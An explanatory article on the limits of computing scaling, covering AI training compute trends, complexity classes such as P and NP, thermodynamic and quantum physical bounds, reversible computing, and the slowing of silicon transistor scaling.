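# Whether Computing Can Keep Scaling: Physical Limits, Neural Networks, and Quantum, Brain-like and DNA Computers

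## What is the scaling problem in computing?

For most of the computer's history, the amount of calculation that a given sum of money, area of silicon or quantity of electricity could provide roughly doubled every few years. The scaling problem is that steady gains require multiplying the amount of calculation again and again, while the means of supplying it improve more slowly. Artificial intelligence has made this problem pressing because developers improve neural networks largely by using more compute. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting billions of numerical settings. Compute is the amount of calculation done or available, which engineers usually count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

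People in the field use "scaling" to mean the improvement of hardware, the improvement of neural networks as compute grows, or the growth in the computing resources a problem requires as it gets bigger. An argument that holds for one meaning can fail for another, and many disputes over the future of computing come from confusing these meanings.

### Hardware, neural networks and problems

Hardware scaling means getting more calculation out of each chip, each dollar or each joule of energy. Three rules of thumb describe its history. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors, or tiny switches, on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, made the first version of it in 1965. Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, is the rule that smaller transistors need proportionally less power, so engineers can pack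 in more of them and run them faster without making the chip hotter. Koomey's law, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, is his finding that calculations per joule doubled roughly every year and a half in the second half of the twentieth century. None of the three is a law of nature, and all have slowed or broken down.

Neural scaling is the fall in a network's error as its developers increase its size, training data and compute. They usually measure this error as loss, a number for how far a model's predictions are from the truth. OpenAI found in 2020 that a model trained with ten times the compute has about 11% lower loss, according to a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk. Each further 11% reduction takes another tenfold increase in compute. Small reductions in loss can still matter a great deal. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 160 times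 the training compute of its predecessor GPT-2, which would lower the loss by a little under a quarter under the 2020 relation. GPT-2 tended to lapse into repetitive noise after a paragraph, while GPT-3 reliably produced sensible text.

The scaling problem is plainest in AI training, where the compute used grows much faster than the performance a dollar buys. The compute in one training run is the length of the run, times the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times the share of the time that the chips are calculating. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Higher spending accounts for the rest. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and 3.5 times 1.49 is about 5.2, close to the observed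 growth in compute. Some of the extra money goes to longer training runs, which by Epoch AI's count have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year. A bill that grows 3.5-fold a year is more than 500 times larger after five years, and no industry can keep that up for long.

### Problems whose cost explodes

Problem scaling is how the number of steps a method needs grows with the size of its input, n. It would exist even if chips improved forever. A method runs in polynomial time if its steps grow as a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It runs in exponential time if n is in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ, where each unit added to the input doubles the number of steps.

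The standard example is a salesman who must visit n cities and return home by the shortest route. Trying every order takes roughly n! steps (n × (n − 1) × (n − 2) and so on down to 1), according to *Alternative Paradigms of Computation* (Gasarch, Hayes and colleagues, 2026), a survey of unconventional computers. Cleverer methods take about 2ⁿ steps, ignoring smaller factors, and no known method for the general problem is much faster.

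| Cities (n) | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps | n! steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 | 3.6 million |
| 30 | 27,000 | 1.1 billion | 2.7 × 10³² |
| 60 | 216,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 8.3 × 10⁸¹ |
| 100 | 1 million | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷ |

A machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, roughly the pace of the largest scientific supercomputers, would solve the problem for 60 cities in about a second using the 2ⁿ method, but 100 cities would take it about 40,000 years. A machine a thousand times faster would still need about 40 years for 100 cities, and in 40,000 years it could solve the problem for only 110. When the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the problem, multiplying a machine's speed adds only a small amount to the size of problem it can solve in a given time.

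Computer scientists sort problems by this kind of growth. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class whose proposed answers a computer can check in polynomial time, even if it cannot find them that quickly. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives jigsaw puzzles and Sudoku as examples. The salesman's problem belongs to NP when phrased as "is there a route shorter than 1,000 kilometres?", because a computer can check a proposed route by adding up its distances. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast way to solve it would give a fast way to solve every other problem in NP. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed in the early 1970s that such problems exist. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the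 Crown* (2026), puts their number in the tens of thousands. NP-complete problems include colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbours match, and finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another.

No one has yet proved whether P and NP are the same class. On 3 December 2026, Fortnow wrote that he believes they differ but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by human or machine. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both used AI to prove VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of the question for calculations that use only additions and multiplications. Fortnow explains that this does not settle P versus NP, because ordinary computers may be much more powerful than that restricted kind of calculation.

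An October result bears more directly on running time. OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT always takes 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. 3-SAT is the NP-complete problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of constraints on three variables each. The new algorithm needs roughly 2 to the power of n × log log n / √(log n) steps, which is less than exponential but still far more than polynomial. It doesn't improve on known methods for the traveling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Fortnow also expects that it will never beat the search method used in today's practical solvers. An algorithm whose running time grows more slowly is eventually faster, but that may happen only on problems far larger than any that people want to solve.

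The growth rates in the table apply only to guaranteed, exact answers to the hardest cases. Scott Aaronson noted in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005) that the usual shortcuts solve some cases of 3-SAT quickly and fail on others. In 2026, Fortnow goes further and finds it hard to name real-world tasks, apart from breaking codes, that still need a proof of P = NP. So NP-completeness is good evidence that a new machine will not eliminate hard problems, but it is rather weak evidence about whether the machine would be useful.

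### General-purpose and special-purpose machines

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device that reads, writes and erases symbols on an endless tape according to a finite set of rules. Today's computers follow the same template. Over the following decades, other mathematicians proposed quite different models of calculation that turned out to compute exactly the same functions. As Gasarch and colleagues recount, converting a program from one of these models to another increases its running time by at most a polynomial factor. A problem in P (solvable in polynomial time) on one of them is therefore in P on all of them.

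A general-purpose computer can run any algorithm at a useful speed. The central processor (CPU) of a laptop is an example, and its flexibility requires circuitry that isn't involved in the calculation itself. A special-purpose chip drops much of that circuitry. Accelerators for neural networks, for example, do one class of calculation, mostly the multiplication of large tables of numbers. *AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that they are tens or even thousands of times faster and more efficient than CPUs on AI work. But their designs are expensive and hard to reuse, and can become obsolete quickly when the task changes.

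Faster hardware doesn't change how many steps an algorithm needs. A chip built for matrix arithmetic performs the same multiplications as a CPU, only faster and with less energy. Aaronson makes the same point about parallel machines: whatever 10²⁰ processors can do in time T, one processor can do in 10²⁰ × T. The same goes for strands of DNA in a test tube. For a search that takes 2ⁿ steps, a 10²⁰-fold speedup allows only 66 more variables, which Aaronson calls "peanuts" for 3-SAT problems with hundreds of thousands of variables. OpenAI's algorithm has since weakened the 3-SAT example, but for the travelling salesman problem, 10²⁰ processors still add only 66 cities.

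### What a new machine could change

Sceptics claim that quantum computers, brain-like hardware and DNA computing do not solve the scaling problem. This claim is hard to assess without defining a solution. A new machine could improve performance once by a fixed factor, leaving the later rate of growth unchanged. It could raise the yearly rate at which hardware improves. Or it could make the resources needed grow more slowly with problem size, for example by solving in n³ steps a problem that used to take 2ⁿ.

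How much a one-off gain is worth depends on how fast demand is growing. If the compute that developers want multiplies by r each year, it has multiplied by r to the power t after t years, and it has used up a gain of g when the two are equal. Taking logarithms gives

years = ln(gain) / ln(yearly growth)

Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 update. At that rate, a machine a thousand times better would cover ln(1000) / ln(5) = 6.91 / 1.61, or about 4.3 years of growth. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the rate is fourfold to sixfold a year, which gives 5.0 to 3.9 years. This uncertainty matters little because the time covered depends on the logarithms of the gain and the growth rate. For the same reason, a millionfold gain would cover only twice as long as a thousandfold one.

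The same thousandfold gain looks far larger next to the slow improvement of chips. At 1.49-fold a year, hardware would need more than 17 years to become a thousand times cheaper to use. CSET's report equates a thousandfold advantage over a CPU with 26 years of Moore's-law progress in CPUs, which implies a yearly improvement of about 30%. Claims that a machine is "decades ahead" compare it with the improvement of chips, while estimates of four years compare it with growth in demand. Both are correct, but demand is the right measure for judging whether AI can keep growing at its present pace.

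The formula also overstates the benefit of new hardware, because it applies the gain to the whole job. According to the Asterisk essay, even the most efficient models in 2023 spent 40% of their training time on calls to memory. If a new chip made the other 60% a thousand times faster without speeding up memory, the whole run would be only 2.5 times faster. Fivefold annual growth would use up that gain in less than seven months.

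One-off gains can sustain growth if they keep coming. Moore's law was a long sequence of them, with each chip generation a fixed improvement on the last. But to sustain fivefold annual growth by this means alone, engineers would have to find another thousandfold improvement every 4.3 years.

A lasting increase in the rate of improvement would help only modestly at first. If a new technology raised the yearly gain in performance per dollar from 1.49-fold to twofold, users would get about 4.4 times as much performance per dollar after five years as they would have on the old path, and the advantage would take more than 23 years to reach a thousandfold. Unlike the advantage from a one-off gain, however, this one would keep growing. Sustaining fivefold yearly growth in compute would still require spending to grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with about 3.4-fold now, so the problem would ease considerably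 but not end.

Slower growth in the computation required is the only one of the three that changes what happens as problems get larger, and it does not always take a new machine. The textbook way to multiply two n × n matrices, the core calculation of neural networks, takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that lowered the exponent to 2.81, and in October 2026 OpenAI lowered it to 2.25. William Gasarch reported on the blog Computational Complexity that a proof in November showed that no method built from the four arithmetic operations can have a lower exponent. The exponent leaves out the constant factor in the number of steps, so a method with a lower exponent may be faster only on matrices larger than anyone uses.

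Among new machines, quantum computers have the strongest case for a gain of this kind. In the 1990s the mathematician Peter Shor showed that they could factor large numbers in polynomial time, which no known method for ordinary computers can do. For NP-complete problems the known gain is much smaller. Aaronson explains that for a problem with n variables, a quantum search that ignores the problem's structure needs about 2^(n/2) steps instead of 2ⁿ. That doubles the number of variables that can be handled in the same number of steps, but every two variables added still double the work.

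## What limits does physics set on any computer?

Every computer, whether it uses transistors, quantum bits or DNA, has an energy, a temperature and a size. These properties limit how little heat it can give off, how many operations it can perform each second, how much information it can hold and how quickly its parts can communicate. Present technology is closest to the heat limit, which is also the only one of the four that a computer could be designed to avoid.

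### The least heat that erasing a bit can release

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer must release heat whenever it erases information. His argument rests on entropy, a measure of how many arrangements a physical system could be in. If W arrangements are equally likely, the entropy is k ln W, where ln is the natural logarithm and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The derivation takes four steps:

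1. A memory bit that could hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2.
2. Erasing the bit sets it to 0 whatever it held before. The two states have merged into one, and because ln 1 = 0, the bit's entropy is now zero.
3. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall. The surroundings must therefore gain at least the k ln 2 that the bit lost.
4. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb an amount of heat Q. For Q/T to reach k ln 2, the heat must be at least kT ln 2.

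At room temperature (300 kelvin), the Landauer limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. MeteoWeb's *Il limite termodinamico del calcolo* (2026) points out that the limit applies to any hardware, because its derivation does not involve transistors.

The limit applies only to operations that lose information. The mathematician John von Neumann had speculated around 1950 that every logical step must release this much heat, but Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) explains that the microscopic laws of physics never merge two distinct states of a whole system into one. The information in an erased bit must therefore go either into another bit or into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. NOT, which swaps 0 and 1, loses no information because the input can always be worked out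 from the output, so there is no minimum amount of heat it must release. AND outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A circuit that performs AND on random inputs and then discards them loses about 1.2 bits each time and must release the corresponding heat.

Present chips release far more heat than the Landauer limit requires. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, estimate that a transistor of the 5-nanometre generation dissipates about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per logical operation, roughly 35,000 times the limit. CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all present chips, also has a practical minimum energy per operation well above the Landauer limit.

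### Experiments close to the limit

Experimenters have approached the limit with very small systems. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues used a microscopic bead that a laser held in one of two neighbouring traps. The bead's position represented the bit, and they erased the bit by forcing the bead into one particular trap, wherever it had started. The more slowly they did this, the closer the heat released came to kT ln 2. Later groups came close with a single-molecule magnet and with a superconducting circuit.

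The most recent attempt, and the most disputed, is *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (Fridman, Keren and colleagues, 2026). The team studied vortices, tiny whirlpools of electric current that form when a magnetic field penetrates a superconductor. They cooled a strip of niobium film to 4.2 kelvin and searched for places where flaws in the metal gave a vortex two resting spots a few nanometres apart, which could stand for 0 and 1. An alternating current rocked the vortex while a magnetic sensor on a fine tip tracked its motion. The vortex lagged slightly behind the force, and the team calculated the energy lost in each cycle from the size of the lag.

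At the best spots the loss was about four times the Landauer limit per cycle, and when the team rocked the vortex slowly, the loss fell below the limit. This is possible because the limit applies to erasing a bit, and rocking a vortex does not erase one. A full cycle moves the vortex there and back from a known position, whereas erasure moves it at most once, and half the time the vortex is already in the right place. At slow speeds the vortex also hops between the spots on its own, so it cannot store anything. To estimate the loss from a real erasure, the team averaged 1,000 simulated runs that each started the vortex in a random spot. The result was about five times the limit at 150,000 operations a second, and they expect about ten times the limit at 250 million.

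One of the paper's three referees opposed publication. TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* quotes the report: "Authors write that they measure work. It is not true." The referee objected that the team had inferred the force, displacement and work without observing them, and asked for a demonstration that a vortex pushed into one spot would stay there. The team declined because drift in their microscope limits still images to a resolution of about 20 nanometres, which is coarser than the gap between the spots. Another referee called the work original and sound. The objection does not affect Landauer's principle, which the earlier experiments support independently, but the fivefold figure is still a model's estimate of an erasure that nobody has performed. The device is also a poor memory so far. At the two spots behind the near-limit result, the vortex hopped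 on its own about 3,000 to 7,000 times a second, so a stored bit would last well under a millisecond.

The university's press release claimed a million-fold advantage over present computers, without counting refrigeration. At 4.2 kelvin the Landauer limit is only 4 × 10⁻²³ joules, 71 times lower than at room temperature. But a refrigerator has to pump the heat up to room temperature, and even a perfect one would need about 70 joules of work for each joule it removed, so cooling a computer doesn't lower the minimum energy it needs. Including that work, each erasure takes about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, five times the limit at room temperature. Compared with Reilly and Lloyd's figure of 10⁻¹⁶ joules for a transistor, the advantage shrinks to about 7,000-fold. Real refrigerators would reduce it further, because at this temperature they need from several times to about a hundred times more work than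 a perfect one. The researchers suggest a more suitable use, as memory for quantum computers that must run cold anyway.

### Speed, memory and distance

Energy also limits speed. To flip a bit, a physical system must change into a state completely distinguishable from its current one. In quantum mechanics, the parts of a state oscillate at rates proportional to their energy, and the state becomes completely distinguishable from the original only once those parts are far enough out of step. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that this takes at least πħ/2E seconds for a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second.

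Lloyd applied this bound to an imaginary "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. He assumed that the machine could use all the energy contained in its mass:

E = mc² = 1 × (2.998 × 10⁸)² ≈ 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules

2E/πħ = (2 × 9.0 × 10¹⁶) / (3.14 × 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second

Parallel processing does not raise this total. If the laptop divides its energy among N circuits, each of them runs N times more slowly.

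Hans Bremermann, a mathematician and biologist, had proposed a similar limit in the 1960s. Setting mc² equal to Planck's formula for the energy of a quantum, E = hf, gives a frequency of c²/h, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram. This figure, known as Bremermann's limit, is a quarter of Lloyd's. Critics objected that Bremermann had misread the uncertainty principle. Lloyd's calculation avoids this problem by using the Margolus–Levitin theorem.

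Even the ultimate laptop would make little progress on problems where the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Using the 2ⁿ method, a machine performing 10¹⁸ steps a second could solve the travelling salesman problem for 84 cities in a year. The ultimate laptop, more than 10³² times faster, could solve it for 193.

Nobody could build such a laptop, because using all its energy would mean turning its matter into radiation at more than half a billion kelvin. Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in 10¹⁰ went wrong, expelling the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus and calculates through the normal electromagnetic forces between particles. It could perform at most about 10⁴⁰ operations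 a second, ten orders of magnitude below the laptop's limit. Conventional computers fall much further short because nearly all their energy stays locked up in their mass and they use huge numbers of electrons to represent a single bit.

The limit on memory comes from entropy again. A system with W distinguishable states can store log₂ W bits, so its maximum entropy fixes its maximum memory. Lloyd estimates 2 × 10³¹ bits for his laptop by treating it as a litre of hot light. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein had found a more general ceiling in 1981. A region of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

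2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits

The number is finite because distinguishing finer details inside the region takes shorter wavelengths, which need more energy. For a one-kilogram, one-litre sphere, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, far above Lloyd's estimate. Only a black hole reaches Bekenstein's bound, and ordinary matter and radiation fall well short of it. A kilogram squeezed into a black hole would have a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres and hold 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, a little under five petabytes.

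Size also matters because no signal can travel faster than light. In one cycle of a processor that runs at 3 billion cycles a second, light travels 10 centimetres, and electrical signals in a chip travel less. A message takes at least a microsecond, or 3,000 cycles, to cross a data centre 300 metres wide. In the ultimate laptop, each bit could flip about ten billion times before a signal crossed from one side to the other. This delay slows any calculation in which each step needs the result of the last, though it does not reduce the total number of operations. Reading a large memory is also slow. At 10¹² bits a second, reading 10²³ bits once would take more than 3,000 years.

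### Why a distant limit is a poor guide to when progress will stop

*How far can we push computing?* (MIT Technology Review, October 2026) compares these limits with present machines. According to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), current technology is about 35 orders of magnitude short of the limit on speed, a gap the magazine calls the least bridgeable. The energy use of chips is less than six orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit.

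Unless its designers avoid erasing bits, a computer would reach the energy limit long before the speed limit. A one-kilowatt computer that erased bits at exactly the Landauer limit would manage 3.5 × 10²³ erasures a second, which is 27 orders of magnitude below the ultimate laptop's operation rate.

If frontier training compute keeps growing at its present rate, it would use up a millionfold gain in efficiency in less than nine years, and a gain of 35 orders of magnitude in only 50. Growth at this rate is therefore temporary, but these bounds don't show when it will end, because engineers may not be able to get anywhere near them. Dennard scaling, for example, broke down in the mid-2000s because transistors had become so small that they leaked current, while chips were still several orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit.

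Landauer and his IBM colleague Charles Bennett acknowledged in *Scientific American* (1985) that the known limits were "terribly far away" from those of real technology and that they could not claim to be guiding engineers. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* notes that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress well before physics does. A limit can also turn out to be narrower than it looked, as von Neumann's did when Landauer showed that only the loss of information necessarily dissipates energy.

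### Computing without erasing

If erasure is the only operation that must release heat, a computer that never erases anything has no minimum energy per operation. This is reversible computing, in which every step can run backwards. The French mathematician Yves Lecerf showed in 1963 that a Turing machine could work this way, but hardly anyone noticed. Bennett rediscovered the idea in 1973 and worked out what it meant for heat.

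The Toffoli gate shows how ordinary logic can be made reversible. It takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. No information is lost, because applying the gate again restores the original bits. Gates like this are enough to build any program.

But a long program accumulates intermediate results, and erasing them would release the heat that the gates avoided. Bennett's solution is to run the program forwards, copy the answer into blank memory, and then run the program backwards until the memory holding the intermediate results is blank again. Copying into blank memory loses no information, so none of these steps has a minimum heat output.

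This procedure roughly doubles the running time and needs room to record every step. In 1989 Bennett found a way to save memory by running longer. Suppose a program has eight stages. Saving the state after every stage takes eight stored copies and 15 stage-runs, counting both forwards and backwards runs. The machine can instead compute two stages, undo the first, and apply the same trick to pairs of pairs. This takes 27 stage-runs but at most four stored copies. In general, a program with T steps and S bits of memory can run reversibly in time proportional to T^(1+ε) and memory proportional to S × log T, where ε is any positive number. A smaller ε requires a larger constant factor in memory. Reilly and Lloyd describe the additional memory as a constant factor, which is too optimistic for long programs that must finish in a reasonable time.

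Reversibility reduces the energy per step but not the number of steps. The energy per step also can't reach zero, because every physical device makes errors, and correcting them requires erasing random bits, each of which uses at least the Landauer energy. By Reilly and Lloyd's formula, a machine with an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per step would have to discard about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits per step, so its minimum energy per step would be about thirteen orders of magnitude below that of erasing one bit per step. Preparing blank memory also takes energy. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) shows that a machine can appear to run with almost no heat if it keeps using fresh blank memory and the energy needed to prepare that memory isn't counted.

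In silicon, the practical attraction of reversible logic is mainly that it can reuse electric charge, not that it avoids the Landauer limit. An ordinary transistor circuit stores a 1 as charge and dumps that charge to ground when the bit changes to 0, losing the energy as heat. A reversible circuit can return the charge to the power supply. *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on software that converts ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones, explains that the charge can flow back only along a conducting path, which exists only if the circuit un-computes the bit. Erasing a bit in such a circuit therefore wastes the whole switching energy, which is tens of thousands of times the Landauer limit.

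Recovering the charge also takes time. If a circuit with resistance R and capacitance C raises its voltage to V gradually over a time t much longer than RC, it loses about (RC/t) × CV² joules, compared with ½CV² for an abrupt switch. Doubling the time halves the loss. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the British startup Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy by a factor of four. That is true of power, the energy used per second, because the chip performs half as many operations per second and each takes half the energy. Two chips running at half speed can together match the original's speed using half the electricity.

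Cutting the energy per operation a hundredfold in this way would therefore take about a hundred times as many circuits to do the same work in the same time, before counting the extra wires and un-computing steps that reversible designs require. *RENESIS* recommends the approach for repetitive calculations that keep the hardware constantly busy. The matrix arithmetic of neural networks fits that description, but the approach saves money only where electricity costs more than the additional chips.

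Vaire has built the most advanced prototype. Its Ice River chip combines reversible circuits with a resonator, which swings the voltage up and down like a pendulum and recovers part of the energy on each swing. Michael Frank, a veteran of the field who now works at Vaire, told Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* that it is the first chip to include both. In an August 2025 test, it used about 30% less energy than a conventional chip on the same computations, according to Science News' *Low power, high tech*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.41 for an adding circuit and 1.77 for a bank of capacitors, at 500 million cycles a second. If these factors are ratios of conventional to actual energy use, the adding circuit saved 29%, in line with the August test, and the capacitors saved 44%. Vaire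 told Kahn (2025) in Fortune that the technology could halve the electricity used for many computations, which is closer to the result for capacitors alone than to the result for working logic.

A factor of 1.41 would equal about two and a half months of growth in frontier training compute. It is an early result from a chip whose designers concentrated on the resonator. Earley told eeNews Europe that they had kept the logic simple, with only adders and circuits that shift bits along a row, and that a second chip would aim for competitive performance, power and area. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire is "much closer" than anyone before it to a useful reversible chip. Shrivastava, another expert in the article, expects the technology to take a long time to become mainstream, partly because gradual switching is slow.

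## How much further can silicon chips improve?

Unlike Vaire's prototype, nearly every chip on sale throws charge away each time a transistor switches, so engineers can save energy only by moving less charge, lowering the voltage or switching fewer transistors per calculation. For about three decades, until around 2006, making transistors smaller reduced both the charge and the voltage, and made chips faster as well. Chips have improved a great deal since then, but much of the improvement now comes from sources other than smaller transistors, and some of those sources will run out.

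### Why shrinking once gave speed and efficiency for free

Dennard scaling follows from a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose that engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its old size, roughly one generation of progress, and lower the voltage V by the same factor:

1. Each transistor takes up 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.49 of the old area, so twice as many fit on a chip.
2. Its capacitance C, the charge it stores per volt, falls to 0.7 of the old value. The energy of a switch is proportional to CV², so it falls to 0.7³ ≈ 0.34.
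3. Current has a shorter distance to cover, so the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as often.
4. Power is energy per switch times switches per second. For one transistor, that comes to 0.34 × 1.4 ≈ 0.49 of the old figure.

A chip with twice as many transistors, each using half the power, runs no hotter than before and does about 2.9 times as much work per second using the same power.

All of this depended on lowering the voltage. A transistor counts as off when the voltage on its gate is below a certain threshold, but a little current still leaks through. At room temperature, this leakage falls at most tenfold for every 60 millivolts the gate voltage drops below the threshold, because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the transistor. The 60-millivolt figure depends on temperature and does not shrink with the transistor. Lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts can therefore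 raise the leakage as much as tenfold.

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates that leakage power was about 0.01% of switching power when transistors measured one micrometre, and about 10% at 100 nanometres. Engineers responded by almost ceasing to lower the voltage, which is still about 0.7 volts. At a fixed voltage, the energy of a switch falls to only 0.7 of its previous value in each generation, instead of 0.34. Twice as many transistors running at 1.4 times the speed would then use twice the power, and even at an unchanged speed they would use 1.4 times as much, so clock speeds stopped climbing. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, slower than some desktop processors of 2005.

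### What replaced it

Designers first used the extra transistors to add more cores, separate processing units that work side by side. More cores help only when software can divide its work among them. The work in neural networks divides very well, which is why the standard AI accelerator became the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip with thousands of small cores that engineers first built to draw images.

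Manufacturers also changed the transistor's shape. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, explains in *Transistor Structure* that the gate of a flat transistor loses control of the current when the channel beneath it is very short. In 2014 the company switched to the FinFET, whose channel is a raised fin with the gate wrapped around three sides. Ho and colleagues calculate that if the 80 billion transistors on an H100 were of an older type, they would leak about 520 watts, most of the chip's 700-watt power budget. FinFETs would leak about 0.01 watts. In TSMC's newest transistors, the channel is a stack of horizontal sheets, and the gate completely surrounds each one.

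Manufacturers now also add transistors by joining several pieces of silicon in a larger package, either side by side or stacked. A package with twice the silicon can do twice the work, but it also costs about twice as much and uses about twice the energy, so most of the improvement in work per dollar or joule comes from shorter connections between the pieces. Stacked pieces are also hard to cool.

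Designers have also reduced precision, the number of bits that represent each number. Neural networks tolerate low precision unusually well. Multiplying two numbers by the schoolbook method takes work proportional to the square of their length, so in principle a 4-bit multiplication needs a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one. But this is a one-off gain, because engineers who have gone from 32 bits to 4 can halve the number of bits only twice more before reaching a single bit. Most accelerators still offer the best combination of speed and accuracy for neural networks at 8 or 16 bits, according to the *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025).

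### How much the shrinking has slowed

The longest record comes from Jonathan Koomey, the researcher behind Koomey's law. In *What's next for computing?* (October 2026), he plotted the average number of transistors on a CPU for each year from 1975 to 2025 beside a line that doubles every two years, which amounts to a 33-million-fold increase over the fifty years. He concluded that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". According to Koomey, the data come from a processor database that his firm compiled with MIT and that MIT released in November. The chart cannot show how much of the growth came from smaller transistors, because manufacturers can also add transistors by making chips bigger.

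Manufacturers' own figures for density, the number of transistors in a given area, avoid that problem. The table's numbers come from TSMC, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips* and, for the planned A14 generation, DonanımHaber's *TSMC, 2029'a kadarki yol haritasını açıkladı*. Customers can use each improvement to gain speed or save power, but cannot get the full benefit of both.

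| Generation | Compared with | Speed at equal power | Power at equal speed | Logic density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | 16 nm | up to 30% higher | 55% lower | 3× |
| 3 nm (from 2022) | 5 nm | about 20% higher | over 30% lower | 1.6× |
| 2 nm (from late 2025) | 3 nm | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower | up to 1.2× |
| A14 (planned for 2028) | 2 nm | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower | 1.23× |

The threefold density gain at 7 nanometres took two steps, because TSMC also had a 10-nanometre generation. Each step raised density about 1.7-fold. The 2-nanometre generation arrived about three years after the 3-nanometre one and raised density by a fifth. At that rate, density would take about eleven years to double. Power savings have held up better than density gains. Production dates have also slipped. Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC would start making A16, a version of the 2-nanometre process with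 power wiring on the back of the chip, in late 2026, but the company's later roadmap gives 2027.

Imec, a Belgian research institute that plans chip technology with the main manufacturers, does not expect shrinking to end soon. Logic density grew about 50% a year from 1998 to 2010 and much more slowly afterwards, according to DonanımHaber's *Yarı iletkenlerde yeni yol haritası*, a report on the institute's roadmap. Imec expects the last generation of nanosheet transistors around 2031. In 2034 it plans to introduce the CFET, which stacks the two complementary transistor types used in CMOS circuits and could raise density by up to 80%. Further generations would follow in 2036, 2040, 2043 and 2046.

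Names such as "0.7 nm" and "0.2 nm" mark a generation's place in a sequence, and no part of the transistor is that small. On the roadmap, the spacing of the finest metal wires would fall from 24–26 nanometres to 12–16, allowing about 3.2 times as many transistors in the same area. Stacking and closer coordination of design with manufacturing would raise the total to 10–12 times as many. If all of this happened by 2046, density would double about every six years. Institutes draw up such roadmaps partly to coordinate suppliers, so the later dates are closer to targets than to forecasts.

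### The memory wall

Cheaper arithmetic helps only as long as a chip can get numbers to calculate with. Most of a large network's numbers sit in DRAM, the main memory, on separate chips from the circuits that do the arithmetic. The memory wall is the gap between how fast and cheaply a chip can calculate and how fast and cheaply it can fetch data. Ho and colleagues collected typical energy costs, which work out as follows for a 16-bit number (a picojoule, or pJ, is 10⁻¹² joules):

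| Operation | Energy | Relative to one calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply | 0.15 pJ | 1 |
| Move the number across the chip | 9.6 pJ | 64 |
| Read it from DRAM | 80 pJ | about 530 |
| Send it to another chip | 16–160 pJ | about 110–1,100 |

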